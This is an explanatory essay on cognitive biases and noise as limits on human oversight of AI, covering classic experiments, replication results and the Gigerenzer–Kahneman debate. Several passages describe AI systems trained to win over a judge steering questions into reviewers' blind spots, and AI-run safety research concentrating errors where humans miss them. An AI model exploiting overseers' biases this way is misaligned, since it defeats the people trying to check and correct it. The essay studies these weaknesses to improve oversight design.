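# Cognitive biases as a limit on human oversight of advanced AI, and whether better reasoning can overcome them

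## Cognitive bias, human oversight of AI and the claim that one limits the other

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard, such as logic, probability or accuracy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea in 1972, and researchers have since studied biases in medicine, law, management and finance. Human oversight of AI means people rating, monitoring, approving or correcting what an AI system does. This requires judgement, so biases can lead people to miss the system's errors in predictable ways. A system that learns from their verdicts can also learn their mistakes.

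A much stronger claim is that human oversight is bound to fail once AI systems become capable enough, because nobody can get rid of bias. Whether that is right depends partly on psychology (how large the biases are and whether training shrinks them) and partly on engineering (how much bias an oversight arrangement can tolerate). Biases could be large and resistant to training, and oversight could still work despite them.

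### Bias and noise

The word "bias" has several unrelated uses in writing about AI. A hiring model trained on skewed records has a data bias, regardless of how the recruiter thinks. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a recent review, reserves "cognitive bias" for a systematic tendency to depart from some adopted standard of judgement. It distinguishes this from a heuristic, a shortcut that simplifies a problem and may work well.

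De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, describes a puzzle that shows the difference between a heuristic and a bias. A small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. The chance of winning is 10% with the small tray and 9% with the large one, yet people often choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. Counting red marbles is a heuristic that gives the right answer whenever the two trays hold equal numbers of white ones. Here it produces a bias, because the standard is the probability of winning and the heuristic consistently leads people away from it in the same direction. Overseers of AI rarely have a standard this clear.

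Noise is unsystematic variation in judgements that ought to be identical. *Precision in the Face of Noise* takes the scheme from Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book on noise and applies it to cancer doctors who outline the area to irradiate. In level noise, one doctor consistently draws larger outlines than another. In pattern noise, two doctors disagree about a particular subtype of tumour. In occasion noise, the same doctor draws differently when tired.

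Bias and noise add up in a simple way. Let $\theta$ be the true value of some quantity and $X$ a reviewer's estimate of it. Then

$$E[(X-\theta)^2] = (E[X]-\theta)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(X)$$

or in words, mean squared error = bias² + variance. To see why, split the error $X-\theta$ into the reviewer's departure from the average estimate, $X-E[X]$, and the departure of the average estimate from the truth, $E[X]-\theta$. Squaring the sum gives the two squares plus a cross term, and the cross term vanishes because departures from an average themselves average to zero. If $n$ reviewers share the same bias and scatter independently, averaging their estimates divides the variance by $n$ and leaves the bias exactly where it was.

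Suppose an AI system gives wrong answers 12% of the time. Reviewers estimate the error rate by reading samples of its output, but they all tend to miss fluent mistakes, so their estimates average 8%, a bias of −4 points. The estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points. One reviewer's mean squared error is therefore 16 + 25 = 41. Averaging the estimates of five reviewers reduces it to 16 + 5 = 21, and averaging those of 25 reduces it to 16 + 1 = 17. Adding more reviewers cannot reduce it below 16, the square of their shared bias.

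The large panel can also create false confidence. The average of 25 reviewers has a standard error of only 1 point, so anyone who looked at the spread alone would report an error rate of about 8%, give or take 2, and would be wrong. Assuming that the reviewers are independent is also optimistic. If their scatter is correlated at 0.2, perhaps because they read the same guidance or talked to each other, the floor rises from 16 to 21.

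*Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise*, a review of work on judgement, concludes that inconsistency, or noise, typically limits the quality of human judgements more than cognitive bias does. That fits the single reviewer above, for whom noise accounts for 25 of the 41 points, but not the panel of 25, for which it accounts for 1 of 17. A finding that noise dominates in individuals is little reassurance to an organisation that pools thousands of ratings, because pooling removes the noise and keeps the bias.

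A cognitive bias does not always produce statistical bias. Anchoring, for example, means adjusting too little from a number seen first. If every reviewer sees the same first number, anchoring shifts all their judgments toward it. If each sees a different number, anchoring pulls their judgments in different directions, and the result looks like scatter. *Precision in the Face of Noise* makes the general point that psychological biases can contribute to either statistical bias or scatter. Averaging does not remove bias that reviewers share, and researchers can measure that bias only by giving many people identical cases with a known answer. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* did this for a learning task, showing every participant the same sequences of observations and comparing their average estimate with the one that probability theory prescribes.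 The two were close on that task.

### Ignorance and lack of time

A reviewer can also be wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with bias. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, listed four reasons why people may give wrong answers when asked what an AI system ought to do:

1. Cognitive and ethical biases, such as favouring one's own group.
2. Missing knowledge. Whether an injury amounts to malpractice may take detailed medicine and law to decide, and some questions need more expertise than any one person has.
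3. Limited capacity to think a question through, especially in a short time. Designing the best transit system for a city is one of their examples.
4. Correctness that is local to a community. In a trust game, where one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return, the right amount may depend on the customs of the group. Asking earlier players how much a person *should* return can reveal it. Asking how much most people *do* return would not.

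A reviewer may approve faulty code because she lacks knowledge, lacks time or is biased, and each cause calls for a different remedy. If she does not know the programming language, someone who does should look at the code. If she had only two minutes, she needs an hour. If she approved it because the comments were tidy and confident, the extra hour may not help, and the useful step is to hide the comments or ask her to run the code first.

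Irving and Askell imagine a person who has all the world's knowledge, unlimited time to think, and someone to point out their biases in a way that helps. Philosophers call the state of belief this person would reach reflective equilibrium, and one could define a well-aligned AI system as one that acts on the person's answers. Irving and Askell are wary of their own definition because humans are not perfectly rational beings with flaws added on, so removing the flaws may not leave any definite answers.

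Current work still makes this distinction. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, contested values, limited attention and throughput, limited reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and verification limited by expertise. Only the first is bias, and much of what people attribute to bias when they worry about oversight belongs under the other four. Evidence that reviewers miss errors does not by itself show which bottleneck is responsible.

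### Fast and slow thinking

Psychologists often explain biases by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, give the usual definitions. Type 1 processes make few demands on working memory and run to completion once something triggers them; they are typically fast and unconscious. Type 2 processes need working memory and can handle hypothetical cases; they are typically slow, conscious and limited to one thing at a time. In the standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, which comes to mind at once, but the correct answer is 5 cents. On the traditional account, the quick answer stands unless slower thinking corrects it.

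Slow thinking has biases too, although that account can lead people to equate bias with haste. De Neys argues that no solid evidence ties the correct answer exclusively to slow thinking. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* reports a study in which people estimated probabilities from a description and a base rate (how common something is to begin with). The more reflective participants made smaller errors, but they tended to err in the same direction, giving the base rate slightly too little weight, so their average answer was further off than that of less reflective participants. In terms of the equation above, reflection reduced variance but increased bias. This is a concern for anyone who plans to pool the judgements of careful reviewers, although it is one study of one type of problem.

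### Where human judgement enters oversight

Shi, Christ and colleagues write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". It does so in three places.

In preference training, of which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known form, people compare outputs and say which is better, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the AI system so that its outputs score well with that model. Random differences among raters mostly average out over many comparisons, but a shared bias does not, and the training procedure cannot distinguish it from what the raters were supposed to reward. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes one such bias, a preference among users for fluent, agreeable outputs that inspire confidence, even when those outputs make them less sceptical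 than they should be. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues state flatly in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that anchoring and related distortions contaminate the feedback used to train production systems, but they add that researchers have rarely applied the literature on bias to judgements of open-ended text. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than its existence.

People also review the outputs and actions of AI systems that are already in use. They read a draft, approve a payment or examine an action that an automated filter has flagged. Automation bias, the habit of giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability and the other evidence justify, makes this review less effective. So does boredom, because nearly everything a reviewer sees is fine.

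Finally, people decide whether a system is safe enough to build or release. Small groups make these decisions, based on test results and written arguments, and they make few of them, so individual errors have little chance to average out and there is little feedback. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if AI agents do much of the safety research behind such a decision, training pressure would concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and people could combine even correct results into an overconfident assessment.

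All three get harder as systems improve. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker judge evaluate the output of a more capable AI system; Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, in *Human-AI Complementarity*, call this amplified oversight. The usual strategy is to break a question people cannot judge into smaller ones they can, for instance by giving the judge an AI assistant or having two AI systems argue opposite sides. People still answer the smaller questions, so their biases still enter the process. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors under these methods as well.

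### Systematic human error as a research problem

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, treats this as an open problem and invites outside researchers to work on it. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda describes an AI model that produces text, code or actions whose quality is knowable in principle, even if nobody can see it straight away. People who are less expert in the task than the model rate these outputs, possibly with help from other AI systems that are also less expert, and their judgements then shape the model. The problem is how a developer can still end up with a model whose outputs are good when raters have odd prior beliefs, wandering attention, biases and moral blind spots. UK AISI calls this a problem of mechanism design, which means taking the participants' flaws as given and looking for rules that lead to a good outcome anyway.

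The error equation bears on several of the agenda's questions. UK AISI asks whether pooling many raters improves alignment. Pooling should reduce noise, but it cannot remove a bias the raters share. Letting raters talk before they rate might expose a shared mistake or spread one. Giving them more time produces fewer ratings, so each rating has to improve enough to make up for the smaller number.

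Weighting each rating by the rater's confidence works only if confidence tracks accuracy. Ball and Richardson summarise experiments by Mata in which people gave wrong answers to trick problems like the bat and ball with about as much confidence as they gave right answers to general-knowledge questions. A scheme that weighted by confidence across both kinds of question would give those wrong answers about as much weight as the right general-knowledge answers. It would help somewhat within the trick problems, since people who got them right were even more confident than those who got them wrong.

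The agenda also covers human auditing of AI systems that may be working against their developers. UK AISI expects that any costly response to an automated alarm will eventually need a person to confirm it. It wants trials of how well people do this when real problems are rare and the code is unfamiliar.

### The claim in three parts

The claim that bias limits oversight runs together three propositions:

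1. Everyone reasons with bias.
2. No training or effort removes it.
3. Oversight must therefore fail once AI systems are capable enough.

Showing that everyone reasons with bias requires tasks with an agreed standard, experiments that other laboratories can repeat, and results for individuals as well as averages, since a minority of people do get the bat-and-ball problem right. The claim would weaken if some people reliably met the standard across many kinds of task, or if the standard were wrong. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that the standard is wrong for many famous biases, which he regards as sensible rules of thumb.

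Whether training or effort removes bias should be tested in controlled trials, on unfamiliar problems and months later. The proposition that they don't remove it could be true even if they reduced it greatly. Irving and Askell cite Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, where the best amateur forecasters of world events kept their accuracy for years and seemed less prone to bias than their peers, and where brief training in probability improved forecasts one to two years afterwards. This suggests that some things help, but it doesn't show that anyone became free of bias. The proposition also doesn't rule out better procedures, which may lead people to sound decisions even if they are as biased as ever.

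The step to inevitable failure is the weak one, because it does not follow from the other two. It needs a further premise about how much bias would make oversight fail. The reviewers who put every error rate 4 points too low might work for a developer that refuses to release any system with an error rate above 5%. Their bias would not change the decision on a system with a true rate of 12%, which they would estimate at about 8%, but it would lead the developer to release a system with a true rate of 7%, which they would estimate at 3%. Averaging does not remove a systematic error like this, but anyone who can measure the error can correct it. If the developer had test items with known answers, it could measure the bias and add the 4 points back. For work beyond human ability, there may be no known answers to measure it against.

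The best argument that cognitive bias limits human oversight of AI is that capable systems change which questions people face. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum post, argues that alignment relies on human supervision and that techniques that work now will predictably fail for superhuman systems. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, makes the argument more exact. It assumes that people answer at most some small fraction ε of questions wrongly, and that nobody knows which ones. But ε depends on where the questions come from. If people err on 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, AI systems trained to win a judge over may pose questions that fall mostly within that 1%. The judge's ordinary error rate is then weak evidence of safety. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Irving and Askell observe that a system trained on human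 verdicts may have no notion of truth apart from what people say is best.

A direct test of whether cognitive bias limits oversight needs judges who know less than the system, questions whose answers the experimenters know, and a widening gap between judges and system. Shi and colleagues studied a case where that gap is still small, collecting judgements from 416 people on 3,957 safety-related items. Unaided panels of three were right 62.5% of the time, and the AI model Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. On 12.7% of items the panel was right and Sonnet was wrong, so a referee who always chose correctly between the two would have scored 78.0%. The panels, despite their biases, still had information that the model lacked. Panels that had help from AI retained much less of this advantage. On the items that Sonnet got wrong, unaided panels were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for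 panels that chose from a list of Sonnet's candidate answers. The comparison was observational, and the researchers had picked tasks on which humans and models both make mistakes, so the results cannot show what happens once a system is far ahead of the people checking it.

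## What the experiments on bias show and how well they have held up

The experimental case for cognitive bias rests largely on work from the early 1970s. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, proposed that people use a few shortcuts to judge probabilities and quantities, and described three. Representativeness means judging how likely someone is to belong to a group by how closely they match its stereotype, such as judging a shy, tidy man likely to be a librarian. Availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Anchoring means estimating a quantity by adjusting too little from a starting number.

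Tversky and Kahneman borrowed the logic of the programme from the study of vision. People judge an object to be nearer when its outline is sharper. This rule has some validity, because within any one scene the more distant objects look less sharp, but it often leads people to overestimate distances in fog and underestimate them in clear air. These errors show that people use the rule. Tversky and Kahneman likewise looked for problems in which a normally useful shortcut gives a predictably wrong answer. Such problems can show that a shortcut exists and which way it errs, but they are a poor guide to how often it errs in ordinary life, because the experimenters chose them to produce errors. Much of the later argument about the programme concerns this limitation.

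### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number that came up. Participants then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in a group that got the number 10 and 45 in a group that got 65. The difference between the estimates was a little over a third of the difference between the two arbitrary numbers. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

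The wheel matters to the design because participants could see that its number had nothing to do with the answer. If an expert had suggested 65, moving towards it would have been sensible.

People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, and those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people multiply the first few numbers and extrapolate, which makes both groups' estimates too low, especially those of the group that starts with small numbers.

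Tversky and Kahneman used the same explanation for errors in judging the probability of a chain of events. Drawing a red marble seven times running from a bag that is 90% red (replacing it each time) has a probability of $0.9^7 \approx 0.48$. Most participants preferred betting on this to betting on a single draw with a probability of 0.50, presumably because their estimate stayed too close to 90%. Staying too close to the probability of a single event also makes people underestimate the chance that at least one of many unlikely failures will occur. If a system fails whenever any of its 100 components fails, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the system has a 9.5% chance of failing. They gave nuclear reactors as an example of where this could matter.

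### Neglect of base rates

In another experiment, participants read short personality sketches and judged the probability that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. The experimenters told one group that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told the other group the reverse.

Bayes' rule prescribes how the make-up of the pool (the base rate) should combine with the sketch. Write $E$ for engineer, $L$ for lawyer and $D$ for the description. Then

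$$\frac{P(E\mid D)}{P(L\mid D)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(D\mid E)}{P(D\mid L)}$$

After someone reads a sketch, the odds that it describes an engineer should equal the odds before reading it times a factor, which is how many times more common the sketch is among engineers than among lawyers. If it is twice as common, the odds are (70/30) × 2 = 4.67 in the pool with 70 engineers, a probability of 82%, and (30/70) × 2 = 0.86 in the pool with 30 engineers, a probability of 46%. Each sketch's factor is the same in both pools, so the first odds should always be (70/30)², or 5.44, times the second. But the two groups gave essentially the same probabilities.

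One sketch described a married man of 30 who was able, motivated and well liked, which gave no clue to whether he was an engineer. The right answer was therefore the share of engineers in the pool, 70% or 30%, but participants in both groups said 50%. When they had no sketch at all, they correctly answered 70% and 30%. So they understood base rates but ignored them when given a worthless description. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judged how much the man resembled an engineer, and resemblance doesn't depend on how many engineers there are.

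### Overconfidence

To measure overconfidence, researchers ask people to give, for each of many unknown quantities, a range they are 98% sure contains the true value. Well-calibrated people would miss about 2% of the time. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, the true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time. Both sophisticated and naive participants were overconfident, and scoring rules that rewarded honest ranges did not eliminate the bias.

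Their explanation is again anchoring: people start from their best guess and don't move the ends of the range far enough from it. They tested this with 24 quantities, such as the distance by air from New Delhi to Peking. One group gave values that they thought had a 10% chance of being above the true figure, or a 10% chance of being below it. A second group received the first group's median values and judged the odds that the true figure was higher or lower. If only knowledge affected the answers, the second group should have given odds of 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1.

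The first group was overconfident, since events it rated 10% likely happened 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious, since events it rated 34% likely on average happened 26% of the time. Changing the form of the question was enough to turn overconfidence into excessive caution. A person therefore has no single level of overconfidence that we could measure once and use to correct all their estimates.

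### Confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, weigh or recall evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It has its own experimental tradition, separate from Tversky and Kahneman's three heuristics. The best-known experiment is the selection task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, showing, for example, D, K, 3 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other. Participants pick the cards they would need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four. Only a D paired with some other number breaks the rule, so the right choice is D and 7. Turning over the 3 cannot refute the rule, because it allows any letter behind a 3.

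In *The Wason Selection Task*, Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird (2017) pooled 228 experiments. They separated abstract rules like this one from everyday rules, such as those about destinations and means of transport, and from rules about what people may do, such as "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19". For the last kind, participants look for people who might be breaking the rule. The percentages below are shares of the four most common selections, which are shown as the matching cards from the example.

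| Cards chosen | Abstract rules (104 experiments) | Everyday rules (44) | Rules of conduct (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D only | 36% | 23% | 13% |
| D and 3 | 39% | 37% | 19% |
| D, 3 and 7 | 5% | 11% | 4% |
| D and 7 (correct) | 19% | 29% | 64% |

The 19% overstates how many people chose correctly, because it leaves out those who made some other selection. In one experiment that Ragni and colleagues analysed in detail, 20 of the 351 participants (6%) chose correctly.

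*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay by a researcher who used to study bias in intelligence analysis, mislabels a figure from this literature. It says that 89% of people choose "the confirming card", which it describes as carrying no useful information, and it credits the figure to Ragni and colleagues. The figure actually comes from Oaksford and Chater, who in 1994 pooled 34 versions of the abstract task with 845 participants, and it is the share who chose the D card, which logic requires. In the same data, 62% chose the uninformative 3, 25% chose the 7 and 16% chose the K. Vindrola and Crupi (2022), in *Bayesians Too Should Follow Wason*, give the same four figures and the same origin. Nearly everyone therefore gets the D right, and the usual mistake is to add the 3 and leave out the 7.

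Even that mistake may not be confirmation bias. If the rule becomes "if there is a D on one side, there is *not* a 3 on the other", the 3 could refute the rule, and people still choose it. In the experiments with negated rules of this kind that Oaksford and Chater pooled, about 15 participants per experiment chose the number that could refute the rule and about 5 chose the other one. People seem to look for confirmation under the first rule and refutation under the second, but they may just be picking the number that the rule mentions, which psychologists call matching. Matching is still a systematic error, but a reviewer who does it needs different help from one who protects a belief.

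After half a century there is still no agreed explanation. Ragni and colleagues counted at least 15 theories of the task and claimed to have eliminated all but one. According to that theory, people pick cards that match the rule unless they gain some insight into the value of counterexamples. Kellen and Klauer, whose abstract appears in *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), replied that the remaining model often fails to fit the data. They also said it is non-identifiable, meaning that the data cannot be used to determine its settings because different settings predict the same results. Neither side disputes that people rarely solve the abstract version.

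#### Choosing and judging evidence on topics people care about

People have no stake in whether a D has a 3 behind it. To study topics where they do have a stake, the standard experiment offers them a list of article titles, some agreeing with their view and some not, and records which they pick. A meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues (2009) pooled such experiments, and *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* quotes its main result, an odds ratio of 1.92 in favour of agreeable information. The essay describes this as choosing almost twice as many items for one's own view as against it, which overstates the effect because an odds ratio compares odds, not counts. If people pick 40% of the disagreeable titles, the odds of picking one are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 1.92 gives odds of 1.28 for an agreeable title, which is a probability of 56%. They would read 1.4 agreeable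 articles for every disagreeable one. That skew could matter a good deal over years of reading, but it is far from a refusal to look at the other side. Hart and colleagues also found that the preference reversed when the disagreeable information was useful for something people were trying to do.

Taber and Lodge (2006) had politics students rate arguments about contested policies, and told them to set their feelings aside and be objective. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* reports that the bias in those ratings reached 30 to 40% among participants with strong beliefs and more knowledge of the subject. The most committed and knowledgeable participants spent 25 to 50% longer on arguments they disagreed with, and used most of the extra time to find fault. When they wrote down their thoughts, they rarely supported an opposing argument or criticised one for their own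 side. Participants with weaker beliefs and less knowledge were more even-handed, but they still had about three times as many thoughts that served their own side as thoughts that didn't.

This bears on a common remedy for bias, which is to ask people to take longer. Taber and Lodge's participants chose to spend longer on the arguments that challenged their views, and used the time to defend those views. But the essay that reports these figures rightly calls the study close to a worst case. The topics were political, the largest effects came from the most committed participants, and nobody in the experiment had to act on the answer. Those conditions are very different from those of a reviewer checking a calculation in which she has no stake.

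It is hard to establish whether the students *wanted* to reach their conclusions. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when a wish for a particular conclusion steers someone's thinking, usually without their noticing. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) distinguishes that wish from the wish to be accurate, and notes that a person can hold both strongly at once. It lists as an open question how researchers can tell whether a measured bias comes from motivation at all. Someone who has read 20 sound studies showing that a drug works has good reason to suspect a flaw in the 21st if it finds the opposite. She will rate that study lower than a colleague who started out sceptical, and spend longer looking for the flaw, even if she has no preference about the result. An experiment that compares the ratings of believers and sceptics will show a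 difference whether or not motivation caused it.

For human oversight, the distinction matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger. If reviewers approve an AI system's work because they want the project to ship, replacing them with people who have no stake in it should help. But if good past experience with the system led them to approve the work, new reviewers with the same experience will approve it too.

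### What the replication projects found

In the 2010s psychologists began repeating well-known experiments on a large scale, and many of the original results did not replicate. The classic judgement biases replicated better than most. The first Many Labs project, which Richard Klein and colleagues published in 2014, tested the same 13 effects in each of 36 groups of participants, 6,344 people in all. Ten effects replicated consistently, one was weak and two did not replicate.

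Anchoring was among the strongest effects. The project used four estimation questions, such as the height of Mount Everest or the population of Chicago, each with a low or a high starting number, and all four effects were larger than in the original research. Framing, a change in people's choices when the same options are worded differently, also replicated, at roughly half its original size. The test was Tversky and Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, in which participants choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. They favour the certain result more when it is described as saving 200 people than as letting 400 die. The two effects that failed to replicate came from priming experiments, in which a glimpse of a flag or of money supposedly shifts people's political attitudes, and were unrelated to Tversky and Kahneman's research.

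A second Many Labs project, in 2018, retested 28 effects from across psychology with a far larger and more international pool of participants. Fifteen of the effects produced a significant result in the original direction, and the median effect size fell from 0.60 standard deviations in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications. This is a reason to discount the size of any bias known only from a single early study, even if one is confident that the bias exists.

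Two claims about politics have held up less well than the classic biases, and both had encouraged the view that evidence and education are useless against bias. The first was the backfire effect, the idea that evidence against a belief makes people hold it more firmly. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* reports that the effect appeared for one question, about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and that Wood and Porter (2019) could not reproduce it even in fairly similar situations. People may give unwelcome evidence too little weight, but it does not usually strengthen the beliefs it contradicts.

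The second claim was that people who are good with numbers are more partisan in how they read data. Dan Kahan and colleagues showed participants a small table of results, described either as a trial of a skin cream or as a study of gun control. The more numerate participants read the skin cream table better than others did, but on gun control their advantage appeared mainly when the right answer suited their politics. According to the same essay, that finding has not held up either. A 2023 study of a large representative American sample by Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. The view that skill makes bias worse has therefore lost its best support, but this doesn't show that skill helps, and the essay says that expertise does not usually reduce confirmation bias.

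### Gigerenzer's objection

Gigerenzer argues that the standard for counting these biases as errors is wrong. If he is right, a bias can replicate perfectly and still not be an error. His objection does not depend on doubting any of the results above.

Part of Gigerenzer's argument is about what probability means. On one respectable view, a probability is a long-run frequency, so it makes no sense to ask for the probability that one particular man is an engineer, and someone who gives a strange answer to that question has broken no law of probability. Gigerenzer predicted that people would do much better if problems were stated in frequencies, which is how they would have met such information for most of human history.

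Suppose that 1% of the code changes an AI system writes are faulty, and that an automatic screen flags 90% of faulty changes and 9% of sound ones. Many people asked how likely a flagged change is to be faulty give a high answer, because they are thinking of the screen's 90% detection rate. The same problem can be stated in frequencies. Of 1,000 changes, 10 are faulty, and the screen flags 9 of these along with 89 of the 990 sound changes. So 9 of the 98 flagged changes, or about 9%, are faulty. The counts already include the base rate, so people do not have to remember it. Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) tested 15 problems of this type and found that stating them in frequencies raised the share of correct Bayesian answers from 16% to 46%. This is a large gain from rewording alone, though more than half the answers were still wrong.

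Gigerenzer made a similar case about overconfidence. People who answer general-knowledge questions and rate their confidence in each answer tend to be too confident. But when he and his colleagues asked them afterwards how many of the last 50 questions they had got right, the overconfidence disappeared. He also blamed the choice of questions. Quiz-setters like questions with surprising answers, and a rule of thumb that works for most cities or countries will do badly on questions about the exceptions.

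From this he and others developed the idea of ecological rationality, in which a rule of thumb is judged by how well it suits the environment where someone uses it, not by comparison with logic or probability theory. A simple rule that ignores most of the information can be the right choice, sometimes even when time and computing power are plentiful, because it is less affected by noise. Shortcuts can also be justified by limits on computation, but that is a separate argument about what an ideal reasoner could achieve within those limits.

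#### A test case: is the usual card choice a mistake?

Oaksford and Chater apply the wrong-standard objection to Wason's card task. In *Optimal data selection*, a later review of their theory, they suggest that participants choose the evidence that should reduce their uncertainty most, rather than trying to falsify the rule, as Wason assumed they were. They argue that the most common choices are rational by that standard.

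A simplified version of their calculation shows how. Suppose the four cards come from a large pack, and that people consider two possibilities equally likely: either every D has a 3 behind it, or letters and numbers are unrelated. Suppose also that 10% of cards have a D and 20% have a 3. If the rule holds, all the Ds are among the 3s, so half of the cards with a 3 have a D. If letters and numbers are unrelated, only 10% of them do. Turning over the 3 therefore helps people tell which possibility is true. Finding a D behind the 7 would refute the rule, but the chance of that is only 10% even if letters and numbers are unrelated. Oaksford and Chater measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. On these assumptions, turning over the 3 reduces uncertainty by 0.15 bits on average and turning over the 7 by only 0.05, so people are right to prefer the 3.

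The result depends on Ds and 3s being rare. Oaksford and Chater defend that assumption by arguing that most things people make rules about are rare. To check a claim that eating tripe makes people ill, for example, it makes more sense to ask ill people what they ate than to question everyone who feels well. Vindrola and Crupi accept this for ordinary life but not for Wason's task. In the version they discuss, the rule is about even numbers, and nothing suggests that even numbers are rarer than odd ones. Raising the share of cards that fit the second half of the rule from 20% to 50% in the calculation above cuts the value of the card people usually choose to 0.01 bits, while the card they neglect stays at 0.05. When Vindrola and Crupi searched the settings of Oaksford and Chater's own model with the share fixed at one half, the neglected card had the higher value in every case. They compare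 the usual choice to a visual illusion, which is still an illusion even if it comes from a perceptual habit that serves people well.

That verdict on the card task seems right, and it applies to other biases too. A good rule produces errors when it is used in the wrong setting, and its success elsewhere doesn't help anyone who relies on the result. Ecological rationality can even strengthen the worry about AI oversight. If people's shortcuts fit the environments in which they learned them, then reviewers had fair reason to treat fluent, well-organised work as probably competent when people wrote all of it. That rule may not suit a system that produces fluent text whether or not the content is right.

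#### Kahneman and Tversky's reply

Kahneman and Tversky answered Gigerenzer in 1996, in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*. They complained that he had attacked claims they never made, that people are hopeless at judging probabilities and that every shortcut is a failing. Their 1974 paper does call the heuristics "quite useful". They also already knew about the effect of frequencies. In 1983 they had reported that posing a problem in frequencies reduced one of the best-known errors they had documented, judging a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone.

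They also denied that biases vanish when questions are about frequencies, since several of the original demonstrations already were. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper, people heard lists of famous names and judged whether each list had more men or more women. They picked whichever sex had the more famous names, and were wrong each time. Most people also judge that more English words begin with the letter r than have it in third place, when the reverse is true. These questions, like the one about the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, are about counts and have definite answers, so the mistakes are mistakes under any theory of probability.

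Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that people have beliefs about single events and act on those beliefs, so it is fair to ask whether the beliefs are reasonable. Someone deciding whether to release a particular AI system faces a single event. In their 1974 paper, they had already conceded that no simple procedure can test whether a probability judgement fits with everything else a person believes, but they gave a clear example of one that doesn't fit. A gambler thinks tails is due after a run of heads, yet also agrees that coins have no memory.

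Gigerenzer's most lasting criticism, made in his rejoinder the same year, was that "representativeness" and "availability" are labels too vague to predict when an error will occur. Kahneman and Tversky made the stronger case that the errors are real, but an organisation that wants to know where its reviewers will go wrong needs a theory that predicts errors on new tasks, and the list of heuristics does that poorly. The 1974 experiment on the 24 distances and other quantities shows the difficulty, since a small change in the question reversed the error.

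### How large the biases are, and in whom

The effects of bias vary too much in size for one summary figure. Anchoring moved the median estimate by about a third of the distance between the anchors, and ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time missed it 30% of the time. The effects on judging evidence are more modest. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* cites a recent meta-analysis of political bias in which people rated agreeable evidence about half a standard deviation above disagreeable evidence. The essay translates this roughly into a gap of 8 to 16%, such as 4 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale. If both sets of ratings are normally distributed, a random rating of agreeable evidence would be higher than a random rating of disagreeable evidence 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. According to the essay, some studies of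 memory found a difference of about 10% in favour of agreeable arguments, others found none, and a few found the reverse. It argues that such effects compound when they occur at several stages of thinking, which is a particular concern in judgements about AI risk.

Performance depends at least as much on the task as on the person. In Ragni and colleagues' figures, the share of correct selections rises from 19% for abstract rules to 64% for rules of conduct with the same logical form. This is partly because people given a rule of conduct look for rule-breakers, while people given an abstract rule have to find out whether it is true. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) reports, from the fuller version of that meta-analysis, that people who repeat the task and receive feedback switch from looking for examples of the rule to looking for counterexamples. An organisation can often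 choose how to frame its reviewers' task, and can sometimes give them feedback, but it has less control over who the reviewers are.

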